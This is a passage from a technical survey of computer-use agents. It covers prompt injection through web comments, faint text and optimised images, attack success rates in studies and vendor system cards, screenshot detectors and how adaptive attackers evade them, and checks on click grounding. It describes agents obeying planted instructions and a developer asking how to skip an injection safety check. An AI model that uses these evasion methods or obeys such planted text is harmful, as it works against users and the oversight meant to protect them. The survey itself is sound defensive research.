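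Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker can only add text where a site accepts it from users, in forum comments, chat messages and shared files. Their test bed connects OSWorld's virtual machine to private copies of three such sites, so they can test whether instructions on a website lead the agent to damage the desktop, without harming anyone. Combining nine harmless requests, 24 attacks and four variations in wording gives 864 test cases. A script checks whether the damage occurred, because the planted text might also mislead a language model acting as judge.

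In the main experiment the agent starts on the page with the planted text, and an attack counts as successful if it works in any of three runs. GPT-4o in a general-purpose harness carried out 66.2 per cent of the attacks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer-use tools carried out 42.9 per cent. OpenAI's Operator carried out 7.6 per cent, assuming the user steps in whenever it raises a warning or asks to confirm a harmful action. If the user approves everything, the figure rises to 30.9 per cent. Chat was the most dangerous of the three sites, perhaps because the agents trusted direct messages more than public comments.

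An agent that starts on the right page doesn't have to find it, so Liao and colleagues also ran 50 tasks from the beginning. They chose the tasks on which attacks had worked most often and inspected the outcomes by hand.

| Agent | Failed to reach the planted text | Recognised the attack | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 0 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 0 | 24 of 50 |
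| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 30 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 |

Older models were safer partly because they sometimes got lost before reaching the planted text. Newer models reached it almost every time, but before Opus 4.6 their ability to recognise an attack didn't improve as much. Opus 4.6 recognised the attack in half of the tasks and carried it out in the other half. These were the tasks on which attacks had worked best, so the 83 per cent figure for Opus 4.5 overstates its average risk, and the trend across the models is more informative than any single rate.

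### Text that people can hardly see

An attacker can also make text too faint for a person to notice but clear enough for software to read. In October 2025, the browser company Brave published an example involving Perplexity's Comet, a commercial browser that let users take a screenshot of a web page and ask its assistant about it. Brave's researchers put instructions on a page in faint blue letters on a yellow background. Comet extracted the text from the screenshot and passed it to the model along with the user's question, and the model treated the text as commands.

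Brave had reported the flaw to Perplexity before publishing it. Perplexity said that month that Comet uses classifiers to check for planted instructions, including in images, and asks the user for confirmation before taking sensitive actions. These measures can catch many attacks, but the model still receives the page's text and the user's instructions in the same input.

A text filter can find faint words in the DOM if the page's author typed them as text, because the DOM contains them in full, whatever their colour. If the words are part of a picture, the DOM contains only a reference to an image file, so the filter has to read the screenshot, and it must read low-contrast letters at least as well as the agent's model does.

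Attackers can also plant instructions in a page's code that never appear on the screen. An agent that works only from screenshots never receives them, as Cao and colleagues point out, but an agent that reads the DOM may. Giving an agent the page's structure makes its clicks easier to check, but it also gives attackers another way to reach the agent.

### Pictures without words

A picture can carry an attack without containing any words. An attacker with a copy of the model can alter an image until the model responds with an output the attacker chose. A person sees only a product photo or a banner, perhaps of slightly odd quality, and a text filter detects nothing.

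*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker to one region of a trusted website, such as an advertising slot. The region is about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1280 by 720 screenshot. The attacker cannot change the rest of the page, including the buttons.

Their explanation of how so small a region can determine the action starts from attention, the operation with which a model weighs the parts of its input against each other. In simplified form, part $i$ of the image receives the weight

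$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is a score for how strongly that part bears on what the model is computing. The weights add up to 1, so a region with high scores takes weight away from everything else. Suppose that the model divides the screenshot into 1,000 parts and that 100 of them belong to the advertisement. With equal scores the advertisement receives 10 per cent of the weight. If each of its parts scores 5 points higher than the rest, it receives 94 per cent, and the real buttons hardly count. A model performs this operation many times over, so the argument gives an intuition for the attack and falls short of a proof.

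Dai and colleagues tested four open models on 163 tasks, using recorded screenshots of real websites. The agent first describes its next action and then selects the matching control on the page. With the altered pictures, the agent gave the attacker's description in 95.0 to 98.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and also selected the attacker's control in 70.2 to 97.2 per cent. With an ordinary pop-up that had the same aim, it gave the attacker's description in at most 29.4 per cent of cases and also selected the attacker's control in at most 9.8 per cent.

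These rates come from conditions that favour the attacker. The method requires the target model's weights, which developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT don't publish. The tests on recorded pages also stop once the model predicts an action, so they don't show what would have happened next on a live site.

The evidence on whether people would notice the attack is weaker. Dai and colleagues showed 30 people ten pairs of screenshots each, one altered with their method and one with an older attack, and asked which looked malicious. People chose the new method in 22 of the 300 pairs according to the paper's results table, but 8 according to its text. By either count, the new pictures were less conspicuous than the older attacks. The test doesn't show how many people would suspect one of the new pictures if they saw it alone.

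### From a wrong output to real damage

An attacker's command does harm only if the model produces it, the harness recognises the output as an action, and the action works on the actual machine. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured these three stages separately. The attacker controls one 700-by-500-pixel picture on a technical web page and wants the agent to execute a terminal command, such as one that copies a private key or stops a service. Combining fifteen such aims with two pages and four harmless user tasks gives 120 cases for each of five small open models, or 600 in all.

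| Stage | What counts as success | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The model produces the target command | 507 (84.5%) |
| Action | The harness accepts the output as the target action | 282 (47.0%) |
| Effect | A check of the machine finds the intended change | 122 (20.3%) |

If every case that passed one stage had also passed the stage before it, the last figure is a product:

$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{output}) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{action}) \approx 0.845 \times 0.556 \times 0.433 \approx 0.203.$$

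The first drop has two causes. Liu and colleagues measured the output stage on stored images, whereas in the live tests the images passed through a browser, which may crop, compress or shift them slightly. Some models also surrounded the command with explanations or produced only fragments of it, which the harness couldn't turn into an action. An accepted action could still fail because the wrong window had the keyboard focus, the steps came in the wrong order or the agent lacked the necessary permissions.

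Qwen3.5-4B produced the command in 89.2 per cent of its cases and caused the intended damage in 55.8 per cent. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the command every time but never caused the damage, because it clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. A more capable version of the model would probably cause the damage in some cases.

The pictures are also fragile. One worked in 11 of 12 trials at the position Liu and colleagues had prepared it for, but in none of 96 trials across eight neighbouring positions. The researchers prepared each picture for the model it would attack, so their success rates don't apply to an attacker who doesn't know which model the agent uses.

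Agents also attempt more of the attacks that use readable text than they complete. In the main experiment by Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o attempted 92.5 per cent of the attacks and completed 66.2 per cent. Stealing a file takes many steps, and no agent managed it through the forum or the file-sharing site, although several tried in about half of the cases or more. Attacks that aimed to delete a file, which takes one command, often succeeded. A more capable agent would complete more of what it attempts, so the attempt rate may better predict how much harm the same weakness will cause in a later model.

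An incomplete attack can also do harm. When an attacker wants the agent to upload a file and then delete the original, Cao and colleagues count a run that only uploads the file as partial execution, but the file has already left the computer.

In one successful run, the agent saw the picture, opened a terminal and copied the target file to the attacker's folder. It then resumed its original task of installing a program. A check that the program was installed would pass. Opening a terminal wouldn't have looked suspicious either, because all four of the harmless user tasks involved one.

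### Rates that developers report

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their new models. These rates vary with the agent's setting and the number of attempts the attacker gets. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

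If attempts were independent, a 17.8 per cent chance of success would grow to $1 - 0.822^{10} \approx 86$ per cent after ten attempts. The slower rise suggests that the test scenarios differ a great deal, with attacks succeeding early in some and failing through all 200 attempts in about a fifth. The rate after many attempts is usually the relevant one for an agent that reads email, since an attacker can easily send 200 messages.

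Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives much lower figures. According to The Decoder's report on the card, no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a general prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 2.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

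Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, despite zero successes in the test. Real attackers drop attacks that fail and repeat those that work, so their choices aren't random. The browser result also comes from Anthropic's own software, and an operator who connects the same model to a different harness may not have the same protections. Neither test measures control of a whole desktop.

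OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but an operator can't tell from that comparison how often attacks still succeed. In December 2025, according to The Decoder, the company conceded that the problem may never be fully solved.

None of these rates carries over to a later model, such as one in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An operator needs a rate measured on the model it runs, in a test of computer use, and should find out how many attempts the attacker had and whether they could rewrite the attack after each failure. Liao and colleagues used prepared wording, so an attacker who revises it after a failure could succeed more often than their rates suggest.

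## Screening screenshots for planted instructions

A supervisor can first stop a planted instruction when the screenshot comes in. The harness or the vendor's server runs a detector on the image before the agent's model acts on it. If the detector flags the screenshot, the software can withhold it, pause the run or warn the model. The detection rate is the share of attacked screens the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless screens it flags. False alarms matter a great deal because the detector runs on every screenshot and almost all of them are harmless.

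### Four kinds of detector

One option is a small model trained to classify screenshots. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built most of their training data from web pages that a deployed browser agent had read. They made 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in a planted instruction, and trained the model to score the page containing it higher. The model scores overlapping strips of a long screenshot and keeps the highest score, so a single bad paragraph can raise the score of the whole page. On pages held back from training, it flagged about 93 per cent of the attacked screenshots and 6 per cent of the clean ones, and took about 0.18 seconds per screenshot.

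The harness can also extract the words with text recognition and pass them to a detector for written text. The recognition takes most of the time. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.8 seconds per image with a lightweight program on an ordinary processor, and 79 seconds with a large recognition model.

The harness can ask a general vision model whether the screen contains an attack, without training it first. In tests by Du and colleagues, GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds per image, though current models may be faster. False alarms are a bigger problem than speed. Chen and colleagues tried four small general models on their screenshots, and the best flagged 28 per cent of the clean pages. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection against Mobile GUI Agents* (2026) reports that, on phone screens, another small model flagged 58.7 per cent of attacks and 36.5 per cent of clean screens.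 Counting only its most confident verdicts lowered the figures to 47.2 and 33.3 per cent, so its confidence barely helped to distinguish attacks from false alarms.

Larger models are more accurate but cost more. For pages supplied as text, Chen and colleagues put the cost per 1,000 pages at $19 to $181 for frontier models and $0.18 for their own small text detector.

When an application supplies its text, as a web page does through the DOM, the harness can compare that text with the words in the screenshot. Words in the DOM that text recognition can't find on the screen may be hidden or very faint. Words on the screen that aren't in the DOM are probably part of a picture. Harmless pages also produce these mismatches, because they contain labels for screen readers and photographs of signs, so a mismatch only shows where to look more closely. The comparison misses instructions in plain view,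 because they appear in both sources, and it is impossible on a remote desktop.

| Detector | Plain text | Faint text | Patterns without words | Cost per screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pixel classifier | Yes | If its training covered such text | If its training covered such patterns | 0.2 s on a graphics processor |
| Text recognition, then a text detector | Yes, if the wording is explicit | If the recognition program can read it | No | 1.8 to 79 s, plus the detector |
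| General vision model | Usually | Often | Rarely | 14.5 s with GPT-4o |
| Comparison with the page's text | No | If the DOM contains it | No | Text recognition, plus reading the DOM |

### Text and image detectors on the same attacks

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors of both sorts on attacks from six earlier studies, using 991 malicious pieces of text and 2,022 malicious images, along with harmless text and images. Du and colleagues later ran SnapGuard on largely the same images. The table gives detection rates. Each cell in the text and image columns shows the rate for the best single detector on that attack, so no one detector achieved all the rates in either column.

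| Attack | Text detector | Image detector | SnapGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up with extra text around the instruction | 1% | 75% | 70% |
| Comment on a forum or code-hosting site | 61% | 93% | 71% |
| Pop-ups and messages from Cao and colleagues | 55% for messages, 96% for pop-ups | 94% | 81–82% |
| Nearly transparent form field with an instruction | 100% | 78% | 80% |
| Altered product picture within a page | 8–40% | 8% | 13% |
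| Altered pixels across a page | Not tested | 6% | 53% |

Text detectors did best on the nearly transparent field, whose words they read from the page's code. They failed on the first kind of pop-up, whose extra text obscured the instruction. GPT-4o caught three quarters of these pop-ups from the image. *WAInjectBench* attributes this to the visible change in the page's layout. An ordinary cookie banner also changes the layout, so the same detector might flag it too.

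The text detectors judged the altered product pictures from captions written by another model. They caught 40 per cent of the captions that contained an explicit instruction and 8 per cent of the rest. GPT-4o caught none of the altered pictures within pages and none of the pages with altered pixels.

Combining the five image detectors gave disappointing results. When a flag from any one detector was enough, they caught half of the attacks but also flagged 17 per cent of clean screenshots. Requiring a majority vote removed the false alarms but caught only 1 per cent of the attacks.

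### How SnapGuard works

SnapGuard uses no large model. It first measures how much the sharpness of the image varies. At each pixel it calculates the gradient, which is large where brightness changes abruptly, as at the edge of a letter. If $g$ is the size of the gradient, the score of an image $x$ is the variance of $g$ over all pixels:

$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}[g^2] - (\mathbb{E}[g])^2.$$

A busy page scores high because it mixes flat areas with sharp edges. Du and colleagues observed that attacked images tend to score lower. Their two clean examples score above 16,000, while their two attacked examples score 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard treats any score below 4,450 as suspicious, a threshold they chose so that at most 5 per cent of clean images would fall below it.

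To recover faint text, SnapGuard next copies the image and inverts every pixel in the copy that is brighter than 240, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Text recognition may miss letters of brightness 235 on a white background, because the two differ by only 20. In the copy, the background turns black and the letters stay at 235, so they stand out. This works only if the letters and the background are on opposite sides of 240. Letters of brightness 245 are inverted along with the white background, to 10 and 0, so they still differ by only 10.

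SnapGuard then runs text recognition on both versions, pools the words and compares them with fixed patterns. The patterns cover prompts to click something, requests for credentials, invitations to follow a link and commands that override the user's task. The harness blocks or allows the screenshot based on both the sharpness score and the matching patterns.

On average, SnapGuard caught 66 per cent of the attacks and flagged 9 per cent of clean images. These averages include pictures cut out of their pages. On full screenshots, which agents work from, SnapGuard's false alarm rate was 14 per cent. In the same tests, GPT-4o caught 55 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms. SnapGuard was eight times as fast, but an operator with long runs might still prefer GPT-4o to avoid false alarms.

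Without the sharpness score, detection fell to 49 per cent and false alarms to 5 per cent. The score is also the only part of SnapGuard that can respond to a picture without words. SnapGuard caught 75 per cent of the altered product pictures on their own but 13 per cent when they were part of a page, probably because $\phi$ covers the whole screen and an altered patch the size of an advertisement hardly changes it.

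### What the vendors run

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025) gives the first detailed figures for a commercial product. Operator had a separate monitor that paused the agent when it flagged a possible planted instruction on the screen. The monitor caught 99 per cent of 77 attack attempts from test sessions, and 90 per cent of its warnings were correct. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, or about 0.34 per cent.

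No single detector in the table above did so well across all the attacks, but OpenAI's test was small and used attacks its own testers had devised. After one session revealed new attacks, OpenAI raised the detection rate from 79 to 99 per cent within a day. That shows how quickly a developer can update a monitor, but the 79 per cent may better indicate how well it would detect unfamiliar attacks.

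The 90 per cent would not hold in ordinary use either, because attacks are much rarer there than in a test set. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for each correct one. Chen and colleagues studied real traffic, starting from about a million different pages that a deployed browser agent's classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. A panel of three large models classified 5.3 per cent of these pages as containing a real attempt to redirect an agent.

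For Gemini 3.5 Flash and later models, Google offers a feature that scans screenshots and blocks execution when it detects hidden instructions. The feature is off by default, so an operator should check that it is on.

OpenAI moved Operator's check into its programming interface in March 2025. The warning carries the code "malicious_instructions", and the harness has to acknowledge it before the run can continue. In the OpenAI forum post *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check* (2025), a developer who kept getting an error because warnings weren't acknowledged asks how to make the agent ignore it and continue. Having the harness acknowledge every warning automatically would do that, but it would also remove the protection. One of OpenAI's current sample programs stops the run instead.

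Anthropic scans what the computer-use tool returns, including screenshots, unless the operator opts out. When its classifiers suspect an attack, they steer the model to check whether the instruction really came from the user. In 2025, they steered it to ask the user for confirmation instead. The current approach relies more on the model's judgment, and a model can recognise an attack when classifying a page but still obey it when carrying out a task. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models on both activities separately. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in the classification test. Explicitly warning the model during a task may work better, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

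The previous section's attack success rates for complete products are less encouraging than the figures for Operator's monitor. Some attacks on Operator worked even if the user stepped in at every warning, and more than half of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 still succeeded by the 200th attempt with Anthropic's safeguards in place.

### False alarms on ordinary pages

Ordinary pages are full of commands to the user, such as "Click here to continue" or "Do not close this window". Chen and colleagues kept such text in both pages of each pair. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 to 15 per cent of the clean pages in the text versions. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4 to 5 per cent but missed more attacks.

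A detector may also flag text that contains no instruction. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 text detectors on the output of tools that agents use and found false alarm rates from zero to over 90 per cent. One detector gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible attack score. The same detector caught 95 per cent of the attacks in one public test and 2 per cent in another, with the threshold set each time to allow 1 per cent false alarms. It had trained on inputs like those in the first test. False alarm rates were much more consistent between the study's two sets of agent data, and operators can measure them without attacks by running the detector on screenshots from their own normal work.

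Even a low rate adds up over a run. If a detector flags a share $f$ of harmless screens, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ screens is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n,$$

provided the alarms are independent. Over 30 screens this comes to 99 per cent for SnapGuard, 85 per cent for the pixel classifier in *BrowseSafe++* and 10 per cent for Operator's monitor. Successive screenshots often show the same page, so real false alarms would cluster and interrupt fewer runs. Still, an operator whose agent stops in most runs will soon be tempted to switch the detector off.

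### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a fixed set of test attacks, an attacker can adapt to a detector. In *WAInjectBench*, rewriting the planted comments to remove explicit instructions halved the best text detector's detection rate, to 36 per cent.

Chen and colleagues automated the process with a program that plants an instruction, runs the agent, analyzes why the attack failed and rewrites the instruction, making up to 64 attempts in all. They tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with and without their text detector, which replaced each flagged page with a notice.

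| Measure, over 1,024 tasks | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed with the original wording | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attacks that succeed within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attacks that succeed within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5 per cent of the pages with the original wording. But against an attacker with 64 attempts it prevented only about one success in ten, and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. Almost all of the successful attacks were on pages that the detector had passed. The test favours the attacker, who learns what the agent did after every attempt. Someone who plants instructions in a forum comment usually can't see that, but if the product is on public sale, they could buy a copy and practise on it.

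Optimised pictures are even harder to screen because they contain no words to find or rewrite. SnapGuard's sharpness score caught about half of the pages with altered pixels, but those attackers weren't trying to avoid it. An attacker who knew about the score could add texture to the picture until it passed.

### What an imperfect detector adds

A detector that misses some attacks is still useful if a later check catches many of those it misses. The chance that an attack gets past both is

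$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{detector misses}) \times P(\text{later check misses} \mid \text{detector missed}).$$

Suppose the detector misses 7 per cent of attacks and the later check misses 20 per cent. If their failures are independent, 1.4 per cent of attacks get past both. If the later check also misses every attack that the detector missed, 7 per cent still get past both.

Two models that read the same page are unlikely to fail independently. Chen and colleagues attacked seven models separately. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant, but attacks on it still succeeded on about 314 of the 1,024 tasks. On 284 of those, attacks also succeeded against the other six models. If the failures had been independent, that would have happened on about 127 tasks. The study tested agents, not detectors, but the overlap is a reason to doubt that a second model of the same kind will catch what the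 first one missed.

Liu recommends using a detector as a filter alongside defences that don't depend on recognising an attack. One such defence is a fixed rule against uploading files to unknown addresses. Clever wording can't bypass this rule, because it applies to the upload regardless of what is on the page. A model that judges the proposed action has some of the same advantage, provided it doesn't infer the task from the same screenshot.

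## Checking that the click lands on the right control

Once a screenshot has passed the detector, the agent's model responds with an action, such as a click at (648, 108) to open the search box. Grounding is the step that turns an intention like "click the search box" into coordinates, and it can fail even when the intention is right.

### Five ways to miss

The simplest error is a near miss on a small or crowded target. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested models on spreadsheets with lines one to three pixels thick between rows and columns. Claude Fable 5 found ordinary cells and headers almost every time but hit the handle for resizing a row in only 78.1 per cent of cases.

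A model can also pick the wrong one of two similar controls. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a page with three look-alike tables, Orders, Invoices and Payouts, where an agent asked to filter the invoices can easily press "Apply" in the wrong table. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes models that click the label "First Name" instead of the input field below it. Others mistake the formula bar of a Google spreadsheet for a search bar, since both are white rectangles near the top of the screen.

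In some runs in *GUI-Perturbed*, the model named the right control in its reasoning and then gave made-up coordinates. A model may also look for a button that the page doesn't have, in which case any coordinates it gives are wrong.

A scaling error shifts every click. Sacco and colleagues asked for pixel coordinates on screenshots of 1024 by 768, but Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on Google's usual grid from 0 to 1000. The centre of the screenshot is (512, 384) in pixels but (500, 500) on that grid, so a click at pixel (500, 500) lands 12 pixels too far left and 116 too low. The model scored 3.1 per cent before the researchers converted its answers to pixels and 78.1 per cent afterwards.

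A click can land on the right control and still have no effect. The button may be inactive, or the first click may only bring the window to the front.

| Error | Typical signs in the log |
|---|---|
| Near miss | The point lies a few pixels outside the intended control, and the next screenshot shows no change or the effect of a neighbour |
| Wrong one of two similar controls | The label matches the intent and the page responds normally, but in the wrong row or table |
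| Control that doesn't exist | The point lies on empty background or on something unrelated |
| Scaling error | Clicks miss in a consistent direction, by more the farther they are from the top left corner |
| Click that doesn't register | The right control is under the point, the next screenshot looks the same, and the model often clicks again |

Scaling errors are the easiest to rule out, because the harness can ask the model before a run to point at a few known controls near the corners of the screen. When the model confuses two similar controls, the mistake is much harder to spot because each log entry looks right on its own.

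### How researchers test pointing

Most tests of pointing give the model a screenshot and an instruction, then check whether its point falls inside the target's box. If $c_i$ is the predicted point for item $i$ and $B_i$ the target's box, the score over $N$ items is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_i \in B_i],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 for a point inside the box and 0 for any other. A miss by four pixels counts the same as a miss by four hundred. Nothing happens after the prediction either, so these tests can't show whether a click would have registered or what a miss would have hit.

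ScreenSpot, the oldest of four common tests, has 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens. ScreenSpot-V2 corrects errors in the original and has the same number of instructions, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). ScreenSpot-Pro uses professional programs such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB on high-resolution displays, where targets take up much less of the picture. Adding up the software list on its website gives 604 icons and 977 pieces of text. OSWorld-G has 564 items, which separately test recognition, text matching, layout and precise manipulation.

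*GroundingPI* (2026) and *GroundAnything* (2026) each present a research model and compare it with GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 93.2% | 86.7% |
| GroundAnything | 95.6% | 76.0% | 81.2% |
| GroundingPI | 96.2% | 65.8% | 74.8% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a similar score of 92.7 per cent for Astra on ScreenSpot-Pro, with 87.3 for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores have risen quickly since November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.7 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 36.2 and GPT-5.1 3.5, according to a copy of Google's model card on timkellogg.me (2025). GPT-5.1's low score may partly reflect a coordinate mismatch, as with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

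Models still often miss harder targets. In *PointerBench*, Fable 5 scored 97.6 per cent on spreadsheets, 82.4 per cent on 100 professional applications and 69.6 per cent on text documents. In the professional applications, icons made up 38 per cent of the items but 57 per cent of the failures. No leading model reached 50 per cent when it had to place the cursor immediately before, after or between words. If an agent means to turn 120 into 1520 by inserting a 5 after the 1, placing the cursor one character too far right produces 1250, but the log still shows a click in the correct field followed by the correct keystroke.

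### Crowded pages and changed layouts

*ComponentBench* tests whether agents can finish operating a control after pointing to it, using 2,910 tasks that cover 97 types of web control. A typical task takes a person two or three steps. A program checks the final state, so an agent fails if it chooses the right filter but doesn't press "Apply".

The same models attempted the tasks with different views of the page. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1 per cent when it had the accessibility tree along with the screenshot and could refer to controls by number, but 48.9 per cent with the screenshot alone. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the screenshot alone, at 83.8 per cent against 81.5. But with moderate clutter around the target, its screenshot-only score fell to 72.6 per cent, while its score with the tree was 82.3. Across all the models, the same clutter lowered scores by 14.3 percentage points with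 the screenshot alone and by 0.2 with the tree. An operator who tests an agent on a clean page could therefore choose the wrong setup for a cluttered one.

Most of the agents failed on some controls that people operate with one drag of the mouse. The average pass rate was 24.4 per cent for resizing columns and 39.9 per cent for two-ended sliders. Agents usually found the slider but couldn't set it to the right value. The models are now old, and the harness showed no mouse pointer, which may have lowered the scores. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, completed 65.4 per cent of a harder set of 912 tasks working from pixels.

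The share of failures counted as pointing errors depends on how they are classified. A program that analysed failed runs by five models attributed 11.2 per cent to hitting the wrong target or the wrong copy of a control. A language model that read one other model's failures put the share at 31.6 per cent.

*GUI-Perturbed* tests small models on 390 steps from recorded web tasks, showing each page in its original form, at 70 per cent zoom, with smaller text, and with new styles and reordered buttons. Zooming out lowered the accuracy of three models by 3 to 8 points. Changing the style barely affected average accuracy, but it changed the outcome for 14.9 per cent of predictions, with 378 going from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. An agent that passed a rehearsal may therefore miss a particular button after a redesign, even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

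Wording made a larger difference. Accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points when the instruction described a button only by its position ("the button above X") instead of naming it. Larger current models probably lose less, but it is easy to name controls directly in an agent's instructions.

These changes are artificial, and *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that few studies test lasting differences between one user's copy of an application and another's, such as a personalised layout. *RealGUINoise* (2026) does test agents interactively, with changes such as smaller text or a rotated screen. Operators can remove some of this variation by fixing the window size, zoom and theme in the agent's virtual machine.

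### How misses add up

Suppose a model hits its target 98 per cent of the time and a task takes 30 clicks. If misses are independent, the chance of getting through without one is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55.$$

Real agents do better because they see the next screenshot and can try again. If an agent notices every miss and its second attempt is just as accurate, it fails at a click only when both attempts miss. The chance of completing all 30 clicks then rises to

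$$(1 - 0.02^2)^{30} \approx 0.99.$$

Agents often don't notice their errors. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, put agents into 1,216 situations in which something had already gone wrong. Qwen3-VL-Plus recognised the error in 65.4 per cent of cases, the highest rate among the models they tested. It completed 55.1 per cent of the tasks when it took over directly after the wrong action, and 33.5 per cent when it took over five steps later. Low-level errors, such as misplaced clicks, were easier to recover from than planning errors.

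A second attempt may also repeat the first mistake. In *ComponentBench*, 55.8 per cent of the failed runs ended with the agent repeating the same action. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes a browser agent whose harness guards against this. If a click changes nothing on the page, the harness blocks a second click on the same target and prompts the model to take a new screenshot. Controls that switch on and off are exempt.

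Retrying can't help if the miss hit "Delete" or "Send". Let $p$ be the accuracy per click and $h$ the share of misses that do something irreversible. The chance of at least one such miss in $n$ clicks is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - (1-p)\,h\bigr)^n.$$

With $p = 0.98$ and an illustrative value of $h = 0.05$, this risk is about 3 per cent for 30 clicks and 26 per cent for 300. Better recovery raises the completion rate but does not change this risk. The only way to reduce it is to prevent the miss, so the harness has to examine the point before it clicks.

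### Looking up the control under the point

On a web page, the harness can ask the browser what is at the chosen coordinates:

1. It converts the model's coordinates to those of the page.
2. It calls a standard browser function, document.elementsFromPoint, which lists the elements at that point from front to back.
3. It moves outward from the front element to the nearest control, because the point may lie on a word or picture inside a button.
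4. It compares the control's role and name with the model's stated intent, and refuses the click if they disagree.

The look-up needs no model, whereas a call to a vision model takes three to five seconds, according to *RunAgent SuperBrowser*. The paper's version of the look-up starts at the centre of a box that a vision model has drawn around the target. If the label there is wrong, it tries a grid of 25 points inside the box and scores the controls it finds. This corrects a near miss without involving the agent, but the harness should log both the model's point and the one it used, so that reviewers can see how often the model misses.

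The order of the list also shows whether something covers the control. A cookie banner or an invisible layer may cover the search box, and the browser sends the click to whatever is in front. A harness that only checks whether the point lies within the search box's rectangle would allow this click, so it should also check that the front element belongs to the search box. Taking the first interactive element in the list, as *RunAgent SuperBrowser* does, can miss a non-interactive layer in front that receives the click.

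Requiring an exact name match would block some correct clicks. For example, the model may intend to "click the search box" when the page calls the field "Where to?". Checking that the control is a text field helps somewhat, and a small language model can compare the intended target with the field's name. If a page has several "Apply" buttons, the click can land on the wrong one even though the names match, so the harness also has to include the heading of the surrounding table in the comparison. Icons may have no name to compare.

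The look-up also doesn't reach inside a frame from another site, which many shops use for their card forms. The harness then has to use the browser's automation interface to search inside it.

For desktop programs, the harness can make the same check using the accessibility tree, but *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) notes that the tree can omit or misrepresent a target. If the tree doesn't match the stated intent, it therefore makes sense to look more closely at the screenshot before the harness refuses the click. Even if the look-up is correct, the target can move before the click.

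### Enlarging the area and comparing predictions

A second look at the proposed click works best on an enlarged part of the screen. With a display of 3840 by 2160 pixels, the harness has to shrink the screenshot to about 37 per cent of its width and height to meet the limit of 1.15 million pixels in Anthropic's sample code. This reduces an icon 16 pixels wide to about 6. If the harness instead crops an area of 960 by 540 pixels around the proposed point, it can send that area at full size, and the icon stays 16 pixels wide.

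*Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) tested SPARK, a method that lets the model choose the region to inspect. With Qwen3-VL, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro's icons rose from 14.1 to 40.6 per cent in engineering programs and from 35.8 to 67.9 per cent in office programs. In a comparison by *MHVF* (2026), the highest score for cropping on the whole of ScreenSpot-Pro is 87.9 per cent, with GPT-5.5. Astra scores higher without any tools, so cropping may add less to the newest models.

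Zooming in takes time. Bai and colleagues cite one method that lengthened runs by 66.8 per cent on average and another that zooms in up to seven times. A tight crop can also remove the heading that distinguishes one "Apply" button from another. If the first prediction was in the wrong part of the screen, the enlarged image may not contain the target. *MHVF* addresses this by comparing several candidate points. A critic can instead mark the proposed point on the screenshot and judge the whole action.

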